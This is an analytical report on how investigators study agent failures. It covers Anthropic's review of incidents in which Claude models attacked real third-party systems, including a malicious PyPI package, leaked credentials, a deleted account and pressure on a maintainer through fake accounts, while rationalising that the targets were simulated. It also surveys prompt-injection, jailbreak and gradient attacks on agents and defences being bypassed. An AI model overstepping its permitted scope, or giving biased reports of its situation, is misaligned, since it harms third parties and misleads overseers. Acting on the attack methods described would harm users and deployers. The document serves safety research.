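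Length is another difference. AuditBench's tools produced readings for 50 short prompts, and even after several rounds of filtering the investigator, Haiku 4.5, struggled to separate signal from noise. An agent that works for a day processes vastly more tokens, each with activations at every layer. A stronger investigator would cope better, but there is little reason to expect capability alone to solve the problem, since Opus 4.8 gained nothing from such tools on single responses. Gradient attribution looks more promising for agents because it starts from a particular action and ranks the parts of the input that led to it, but so far its advantage has been measured only on a two-billion-parameter model reading ten labelled fields.

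The results for planted behaviour apply almost directly in one realistic situation, where a company builds an agent on a fine-tuned model that a stranger has trained to leak passwords and uploaded to a public site. If the original model is also public, an outside researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's, as Minder and colleagues did. A careless attacker would probably leave a readable trace, but one who had read their paper would mix plenty of ordinary text into the training data to hide it.

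## Reading internals after real agent incidents

Researchers have tried the tools in the previous section mostly on chat models with planted secrets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers agents that broke into other people's computer systems during tests, though nobody had trained them to. The company's researchers read the agents' reasoning, asked them questions, reran them from edited transcripts and examined their activations, so readers can see roughly what each method added to explaining the same failure. The assessment doesn't measure uplift, because nobody worked on the incidents without the internals. The investigators were also Anthropic staff studying Anthropic's own models, with tools that few outsiders have.

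### The four incidents

Each incident began as a capture-the-flag exercise, a cybersecurity test in which the model must break into a practice target and retrieve secret text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

Anthropic is most worried by an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model spent most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions trying to upload the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the machines leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a live database.

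Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one it was supposed to attack, because their names were nearly the same. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In another incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, and the model searched for it and broke into an unrelated party's system. In the last incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it ended up inside a third party's machine.

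### How the incidents came to light

None of these incidents was found by looking inside a model. After OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had gotten into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic responded by reviewing about 141,000 of its own runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An AI agent searched the runs and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a batch of transcripts that the agent missed and staff came across in August while collecting material for METR.

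Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search depended on the logs, which count as outside-the-box access. A researcher with Mythos 5's weights but no logs would have had to reproduce the failure before studying it.

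Anthropic had complete access to its models before release, but its audits didn't reveal misalignment this severe. It says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. After the incidents, it built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to elicit the behaviour. The models were also correct when they wrote that the environment was fake. Still, a failure that appears in about four runs out of five is easy to find with the right scenario. The earlier audits lacked that scenario, which can be written without access to the weights.

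### What Mythos 5 wrote while it worked

Anthropic's main method was to read the chain of thought alongside the actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and not okay, but then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

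In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic largely accepted this account. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September it thought the reasoning was biased, and regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. This is a good argument against relying on the chain of thought alone, and a reason to find out which methods changed the company's mind.

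In one comparison, the researchers showed each tool result from the run, with no context, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The separate instances judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled only three results, or about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

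Part of the gap between 79% and 1% has explanations other than bias. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the agent was working on a task and could ignore the issue. The agent also had reason to expect a simulation, because its prompt ruled out internet access and the exercise had in fact started on simulated machines. It should therefore read an ambiguous result differently from a newcomer. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, but the comparison can't show how much of it is due to bias.

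### Interrupting the agent with questions

The researchers also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a message from a human, and recorded the model's reply. Just after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%. After the first compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary, the figure dropped almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. It rose again to around 30–40% after the second compaction, which suggests that the contents of the summary affected the model's answers.

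The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its reply was a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

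Anthropic points out that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed. It also found that asking the model generally what was going on often produced a different answer from asking specifically about the internet. A single answer is therefore poor evidence, but an investigator can learn from the pattern across many answers even when each one is unreliable.

### Resampling

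A transcript records one run, which can't show whether an action was typical or what brought it about. Resampling addresses both problems. The investigator cuts the transcript just before the action, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it takes the action. The investigator then changes something before the cut, such as a tool result, an instruction or a line of reasoning, and repeats the count:

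effect of the edit = P(action after the edit) − P(action with the original text)

The o3 experiment described earlier, in which researchers removed or inserted reasoning about being tested, was an example of this. The method is harder to use with an agent because the model will call tools as it continues, and it could attack a real company again. For continuations of several steps, Anthropic had another Claude model make up the tool results, which may be unrealistic. The agent's earlier misconduct also stays in the transcript, so the model may continue to misbehave partly because it has already done so.

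The researchers made the tool results look more clearly real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, the same as before. At an earlier point, before it had done any harm, it acted outside the sandbox in 74% to 89% of continuations, whether the researchers added evidence that the system was real, evidence that it was fake, or no evidence.

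These results are hard to reconcile with the July account. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, making it doubt they were fake should have made it more cautious. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was stated explicitly in the tool result that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

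The researchers suspected that Mythos 5 was continuing largely because it had already started. To test this, they inserted a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own activity undid more than half of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. This finding is probably the most useful one for people who run agents, since it suggests repeating the limits throughout a long task instead of stating them once at the start.

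### What the activations added

The researchers then used two tools to check whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state. The first was the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder converts its input into another form from which it can rebuild the input. In an NLA that form is ordinary language, so a researcher supplies an activation and gets back a paragraph describing it. The description is general, whereas an activation oracle answers a particular question, but the output of either can be made up.

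The second tool was the template lens. For a given word, such as "perhaps", researchers find the places where it occurs in a large body of text, record the model's activation just before each one, and average them:

template for a word = average of the activations that come just before that word

The tool then scores how closely a new activation resembles the template. Like the logit lens, it produces a score for a single word, but it does so by comparing the activation with recorded examples instead of using the model's own scoring step.

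The researchers used the template lens to examine sentences in which Mythos 5 stated without hedging that its environment was simulated. The lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, so about seven in ten of those detections would have occurred anyway. The excess may reflect unspoken doubt, but the lens can't show what the doubt was about.

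Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA's descriptions contained signs that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real payment page that had just loaded.

Anthropic reports no control for the 19%, so it is difficult to interpret. The obvious comparison is the part of the exercise that ran on simulated machines. If the NLA described those machines as "real" about as often, the 19% would mean very little. The word is also ambiguous, since a "real" payment page might only be one that loaded properly instead of returning an error.

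The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had told a questioner that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. They ran it five times on each answer and counted a signal as stable if at least three runs each produced language about rationalising on ten or more tokens. They found a stable signal in 103 answers (4%). Some of the descriptions portrayed the model as building a justification for continuing.

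Anthropic itself offers a benign explanation for this result. In those answers the model was arguing that its situation was simulated, and it probably would have gone on with the task, so the NLA may just have been describing the text. This is close to the text inversion problem with activation oracles.

Anthropic concluded that the activation readings were inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal beliefs. It trusted the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and was less sure of resampling and interpretability. This ranking is slightly odd, because the chain of thought had misled the company in July, and elsewhere in the assessment the company expresses most confidence in results that compare conditions, as the resampling experiments do. Still, nothing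 in the assessment justifies ranking the activation readings higher.

### The other two models

A single transcript can be misleading, as the internal research model's shows. The model reasoned for roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet it had reached was real, and got the answer wrong. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped its attack. A person reading the transcript would probably give the model credit for stopping. But when the researchers reran it from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

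How reassuring the 5.5% figure is depends on whether the model's decisions to stop are independent. If the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions (1 − 0.945^20). But if a run that fails to stop once is likely to keep failing, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to true. It did find that the model always backed off when its reasoning began with a statement that the environment was real, and never did when its reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated.

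The NLA produced a consistent signal of rationalisation at one point in this model's run, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was looking for reasons to continue. Otherwise the white-box tools found no sign that it was hiding doubts in its reasoning. The researchers also asked the model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 answers it said no but continued with the task, and 10 of those answers showed a stable signal of rationalisation. Answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped showed none, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of these it examined. The model said no and didn't continue in only 15 of the answers to this question. If the comparison group was that small, there would be about an even chance of finding no signals in it even if they were equally common in both groups.

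The researchers could learn about the bias more directly by asking the research model about it. When they suggested that it had been explaining away evidence, it agreed at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them.

The assessment reports no activation readings for Opus 4.7, but its explanation for this model is the clearest of the three. The model attacked because it assumed it had permission. It said yes 89% of the time when asked whether the target was a real company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. It seemed to think that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. The researchers then tested both beliefs by resampling. A record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate of action against it almost unchanged, at 67% instead of 69%. A banner prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%,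 and nearly all of the remaining actions were read-only. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

### Are internals most useful when self-reports are biased?

Defenders of white-box access reasonably reply that the chain of thought and the follow-up answers are both the model's own reports. These reports work well when they are truthful, but investigators most need help when they aren't, and then the internals may be the only independent evidence. Anthropic similarly notes that resampling and interpretability do not rely on self-reports and can be especially useful for studying biased reasoning.

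Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody.

However, researchers can avoid relying on self-reports without reading activations. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and gave the monitor only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the rate of flags rose to about 50%. This would not work in every case, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Most of the evidence of bias in Mythos 5 also came from comparing the model's answers in and out of context, in private and in public, and before and after an edit. These comparisons don't depend on any one answer being true.

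Whether reading internals helps also depends on why a model's statements are unreliable. A lying model presumably represents the truth somewhere, and a good enough tool could find it. But if the model has come to believe something false, its activations may contain the same false belief, and reading them would only confirm what it said. The behavioural experiments showed that Mythos 5's conclusions did not follow from its evidence and hardly affected its actions, but could not settle whether it represented the truth internally. The defenders are right that internals might be the best place to look for an answer, but the tools gave only faint and ambiguous signals on this question, where they should have had an advantage.

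Better readings would not solve the problem from the Pando benchmark, that a model can represent something without acting on it. Even if the NLA's output had been "this is real" at every step, an investigator would still have to suppress that representation and see whether the behaviour changed. This test would require white-box access and give much stronger evidence than a description, but Anthropic does not report one here.

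Anthropic found no single root cause, but it learned more about causes from its training records. It compared the released Mythos 5 with another version that had split from it midway through training. The other version received more exercises meant to teach good conduct, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. On a 1 to 10 scale of biased reasoning, with higher scores meaning more bias, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. Anthropic had left early exercises of this kind out of the released model, partly because they seemed to make it lazy, and now calls that a mistake. An outsider with only the finished weights could not have compared the two versions.

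### What an outsider could repeat

Most of the assessment needs less than the weights:

| Method | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The transcript, with the raw reasoning |
| Judging tool results out of context | The transcript and ordinary queries to the model |
| Follow-up questions | A service that accepts a long transcript and lets the user add a message |
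| Resampling after edits to tool results or instructions | The same, plus a second model to simulate the tools |
| Resampling after edits to the reasoning | Control over how the chain of thought begins |
| NLAs and the template lens | Activations, or a provider that runs the tools on request |
| Comparing branches of training | Intermediate versions of the model and details of its training |

The provider's safeguards are the practical obstacle to the query-based methods. Anthropic tested the classifiers that block hacking on its Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 models, and they all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each incident transcript. An ordinary customer who tried to replay the incidents on those services would therefore be blocked early in each transcript. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse, but resampling it properly would require access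 to Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

AISI had that kind of access when it investigated its own incident with the same model. It had the full chain of thought and ran the models without the cyber classifiers. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary the agent was working from to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the agent continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

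After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after sixteen it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real and looked for them in the model's answers. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model carry on.

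Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which is essentially the diagnosis Anthropic had reached. They based this on the chain of thought, direct questions and edited transcripts, without reading activations. They describe the chain of thought as crucial to understanding the incident at all. They felt they lacked information about training, which they needed to test their ideas about the cause.

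This is the closest available comparison between investigators with and without access to internals on real agent failures, and it suggests that internals added little. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams worked closely together and Anthropic had published its diagnosis six weeks earlier, so AISI didn't have to come up with the idea of biased reasoning on its own. AISI is also a government body with access that most outside researchers can't get.

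METR could provide a more independent check. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and gives it transcripts and access to staff, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a METR assessment published in October, but it covers a company report from August and relies on that report alone.

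## Using gradients to find inputs that make agents misbehave

In Anthropic's four incidents, nobody had tricked the models, and the investigators worked backwards from failures that had already happened. Researchers can also look for failures in advance by searching for text that would make an agent do harm. Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access partly because gradients are supposed to guide this search. Researchers have tried this kind of search on agents that use tools as well as on chat models.

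### What a gradient adds to a query

Suppose the server agent reads a log file in which an attacker can write a line. Call the attacker's text s, everything else the model reads c, and the harmful action a (here, a call to the deletion tool). The attacker looks for

the s that makes log p(a | c, s) as large as possible

where p(a | c, s) is the probability that the model takes action a after reading c and s. The logarithm registers progress that doesn't yet show in the agent's behaviour. If a new wording raises the probability of deletion from one in a billion to one in a million, nobody watching the agent will notice, but log p rises by 6.9.

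If s is 20 tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts. There are 20 × 50,000, or one million, ways to change a single token. A researcher who can only query the model has to run it on all million to find out which change is best.

With the weights, a single calculation gives an estimate for all million. Let v be the list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model, and g the gradient with respect to that list. For any replacement token,

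change in log p ≈ g · (v_new − v_old)

Suppose each list has only two numbers, the current token is (1, 1), and g is (2, −1). Replacing the token with (2, 1) should raise log p by 2, while replacing it with (1, 3) should lower it by 2. The researcher can test the first replacement and skip the second.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the old token and the new one. It is reliable for tiny changes, but replacing a token is a large change, so the researcher still has to run the model on the candidates with the best estimates to see which ones work. The gradient's usefulness depends on how often they do.

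### Jailbreaks built on open models

Gradient search on language models became prominent with Zou and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and keeps the best one it tests. They used it to find jailbreaks, inputs that make a chat model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

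Surprisingly, prompts that GCG built on open models also worked on closed ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that prompts built on Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1. If such transfer were dependable, outsiders could find failures in any closed model by working on an open one, and would have much less need for the closed model's weights.

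*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes transfer as a major vulnerability. It argues that no black-box method can produce a universal jailbreak (one that works with almost any harmful request) for large frontier models, so attackers would build one on an open model and reuse it on the frontier models.

Jailbreaks don't always transfer between models, though. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that transfer depends on how strongly the jailbreak works on the source model and how similarly the two models represent text. They also increased transfer by training the source model on the target's answers to harmless prompts. An outsider can therefore make an open model a better stand-in for a closed one using only the closed model's ordinary answers. These findings are for jailbreaks and may not hold for attacks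 on agents.

### Attacking web agents through images

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that browse a shopping site, a forum and a classifieds site. They wrote 200 tasks in which the attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller who can edit only their own listing. The attacker might aim to make the agent add a particular item to the basket, or to misinform the agent's user about a price.

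The agents ran on closed models such as GPT-4o, but some also used a captioner, a small open-weight model that describes pictures to the main model. With the captioner's weights, Wu and colleagues could calculate changes to a product photo that made the captioner write what the attacker wanted. The changes were too small for a person to notice and affected less than 5% of the pixels on the page.

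| Attack on agents using GPT-4o | Weights needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photo, aimed at the open captioner | The captioner's | 31% |
| Altered photo, built on other open image models, with GPT-4o writing the captions | Those of the stand-in models | 19% |
| The same, without captions | Those of the stand-in models | 10% |
| Text added to the listing | None | 40% |

Gradients were useful in this experiment because the target was an image. Surprisingly, the most useful weights belonged to a minor component that anyone could download, and the attacker didn't need GPT-4o's. An outsider auditing an agent should therefore find out which open models it contains.

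The two attackers had different powers, so the 40% for plain text doesn't mean gradients were useless. The text attacker could add words to the listing that other shoppers might see, while the image attacker could only make imperceptible changes to a photo. Wu and colleagues didn't test text built with gradients because none of the agents' text-reading components had open weights.

### Gradients against a language-model attacker

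The most direct comparison of text attacks on agents is Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr's *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). They used AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. Each of their 80 test cases paired a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending an unauthorised email. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal.

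Hofer and colleagues ran two attacks against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first was GCG, adapted to text that an agent reads through a tool. The second was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes an attack, a second scores the agent's response, and the first uses the score to write improved versions. TAP needs only the agent's visible responses. In some runs the attack had to work for one known task, and in others the same wording had to work across many.

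| Method | Success on one known task | Success across many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, with gradients | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 writing the attacks | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini writing the attacks | 36.6% | 10.7% |

With GPT-5 as the attacker, the black-box method, TAP, succeeded almost twice as often as GCG, which used the weights. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per single-task attack compared with 1.5 hours for GCG. But TAP relied on an attacker model much stronger than the target, while GCG had no such help. With the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker, TAP did worse than GCG at producing attacks that worked across many tasks. The failures outsiders can find by querying therefore depend heavily on which attacker model they can use and whether its safety training lets it cooperate. Some of the attacks GPT-5-mini wrote contained a warning to the target that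 they were attacks.

To isolate the gradient's contribution, Hofer and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that chose candidate replacements at random instead of using the gradient, but was otherwise identical. On the email and workplace-chat tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the version with gradients. The gradient was apparently no better than chance at finding useful replacements. The random version still needs the model's probabilities to score each candidate, so someone who sees only the model's text can't use it. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) proposes a gradient-free search for chat jailbreaks that, according to Hofer and colleagues, matches gradient methods on that task.

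At a roughly equal budget, using gradients worked worse than TAP on Qwen. This doesn't show that access to weights is a disadvantage, because anyone with Qwen's weights could also run TAP.

### Did success in chat predict success in agents?

Hofer and colleagues contrast their results with the success rates above 80% that researchers often report for jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and goals, but the agent task is harder. An attack on an agent has to make the model call the right tool with the right details while it is also working on a legitimate task, whereas a jailbreak only has to make the model write the forbidden text.

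Transfer fell even further when Hofer and colleagues tried GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B on other models without further optimisation. Between 22% and 36% of the attacks worked on larger Qwen models. Fewer than 2% worked on each of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these agents, access to just any model's downloadable weights is not enough, contrary to the hopeful conclusion from 2023. However, Hofer and colleagues used only one small source model, and they note that optimising on several at once might improve transfer. Nobody knows yet whether the much stronger open models of late 2026 would make better sources.

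### Two public competitions

People often attack agents without using gradients, and two competitions measured how well they do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan AI organised it, and AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios, through a web page that hid the models' names. Prizes totalled $171,800.

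The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Prompt injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests to the agent. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts in nearly every scenario.

A successor competition was harder because the agent also had to hide its actions from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would probably do worse.

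The competitions don't measure uplift, because no participant had a method that used weights. They do show that black-box access is enough to find very large numbers of failures in closed agents. Dziemian and colleagues found one human-written template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes. It tells the agent that it is in a simulation with a control panel. This result weakens the claim in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attackers need open weights to build universal attacks, at least for agents.

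The second competition also helps explain why attacks developed on small open models fail to transfer. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that work on a robust model seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share, whereas weaker models are also vulnerable to simple tricks.

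The results may exaggerate transfer because participants could try the same idea on several models, and 44 attacks is a small sample. But the same asymmetry appeared in the first competition. It suggests that the best weights for building transferable attacks would be those of the most robust models, which developers keep closed. An outsider who can only query such a model may learn more about other closed agents than one who has the weights of a weaker model.

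### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared a wider range of methods for attacking 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences protect chat models from jailbreaks, and others protect models or agents from prompt injection. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model mutates earlier attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

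Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two defences that mark off or repeat the user's instructions let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but more than 95% of the attacks found by the search. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96% in an agent test.

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend other methods. They picked whichever attack they expected to work on each defence, so most of their results don't compare methods directly. In one case where they report two methods, on a defence against chat jailbreaks, reinforcement learning had a success rate of 98% and gradients 96%, so gradients can evidently work in chat. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human participants collectively succeeded in every case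 and the automated search in 69%.

Information about the software around a model can also help researchers find failures, and those with access to the weights would not necessarily have it. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had the full description.

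### Attackers that learn

Since then, reinforcement learning has improved the most. Researchers let an attacker model write many attacks, reward it for those that succeed, and update its weights so that similar attacks become more likely. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) note that for the part of their reward that measures an attack's success, the attacker only needs to know whether the agent carried out the planted action. An outsider can check that with a test copy of the agent.

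OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used this approach on its own browser agent. The approach's successor, GPT-Red, sends prompts and observes responses, and it trained against a group of defending models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in an internal copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then made the real machine cut prices and cancel a customer's order.

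Only nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than automated search. The comparisons differ in many ways, and GPT-Red's training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of its kind. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal, so its success is better evidence of what a developer can find by querying than of what outsiders can find.

Outsiders have since built a smaller attacker of this kind. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained Qwen3-4B to attack agents without access to the target's weights or probabilities. Training it directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra failed completely, because every attack failed and the attacker had nothing to learn from. If each attack succeeds with probability q, the chance that a batch of K attacks contains both successes and failures, which the training needs, is

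1 − (1 − q)^K − q^K

If each attack independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in a batch of ten is about 89% when q is 0.2 but only 1% when q is 0.001. Gradients should help most when q is this low, because log p has a slope even where no attack succeeds.

Yin and colleagues got around the problem without gradients. They trained the attacker on an easier model first, then moved on to each harder one once the attacker occasionally succeeded against it. Given up to ten tries per case, the trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna in 93.8% of 560 test cases, against GPT-5.6-Terra in 45.0%, and against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained against, in 47.3%. The choice of easier models mattered a great deal. With a badly chosen first target, the attacker's success rate on GPT-5.6-Luna was 1.4%.

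So these researchers needed the weights of the attacker model, not those of the agents it attacked. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, and an outsider can do that freely only with an open-weight model. A four-billion-parameter model that anyone can download was enough to attack closed agents.

### Why gradients help less with agents

A gradient describes a single pass through the model, whereas an agent's failure may take dozens of steps. Once the model calls a tool, the result depends on a disk, a website or another person, and the researcher can't compute gradients through any of these. The researcher can calculate how s affects the next action, but not how that action will change the files the agent reads ten steps later. An attack can succeed at one step and still fail overall. In Wu and colleagues' captioner attack, the captioner wrote what the attacker wanted 92%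 of the time, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of cases.

The objective is also a poor fit for agents, because the researcher has to write down the exact output to aim for. Tool calls are long and have to follow a strict format. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, aiming for them directly worked worse than aiming for a sentence in which the model announces the action, so they used the sentence. A model can announce an action and then get it wrong or never take it, so a high score on this objective doesn't guarantee that the agent will misbehave.

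Discrete text makes it even harder to use gradients to search for inputs, as the experiment with random replacements showed. This is consistent with the Pando benchmark, where gradients were the best tool for reading a model's internals, because that task only required identifying which parts of an existing input mattered. Searching for new inputs requires predicting the effect of words that aren't in the input yet.

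GCG tends to produce strings of unrelated words and symbols, which a filter outside the model can flag as abnormal. If the filter is a separate program on the provider's servers, researchers can't learn how to get past it from the weights of the agent's model. Language models used as attackers write ordinary sentences, and they can use whatever response the filter gives. Nasr and colleagues fed the filters' scores back to their search, which got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

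Methods that judge an attack by its result avoid most of these difficulties. If the unauthorised email went out, the attack worked on the model, the tools and the filters together. An entire run often yields only a single yes or no, but that result shows directly whether the failure occurred.

Readable attacks are also more useful for understanding why an agent failed. Blunt claims of authority often redirected Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 presented the harmful action as a normal part of the document or as a step the user's task required. This suggests a pattern that someone can test and fix. An unreadable string shows that a failure exists but gives little indication of when it would occur in practice.

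### Testing defences against the worst case

Defenders of gradient methods can accept all this and still want testers to have the weights. Computer security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power. A defence that works only because attackers lack the weights will fail if the weights leak, and it can't protect an open-weight model. On this view, testers should have every advantage an attacker might one day have, whether or not most attackers have it now.

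Gradient attacks are also improving. *Claudini* (2026) used AI coding agents to design new attack algorithms, starting from more than 30 published ones. The best new algorithm succeeded in every test against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method, even though the agents had developed it on other models. Running it still required the target's weights. Judging gradient attacks by GCG, a method from 2023, may therefore underrate them.

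*Claudini* tested whether an attack could make the model output one fixed word, which is much easier to write as an objective than a harmful action in a long agent run. Nasr and colleagues had already broken the same defence in 96% of cases in an agent test, using a search that needed no gradients. The two results come from different tests, but they suggest that gradients would reveal few weaknesses that a determined black-box attacker would miss.

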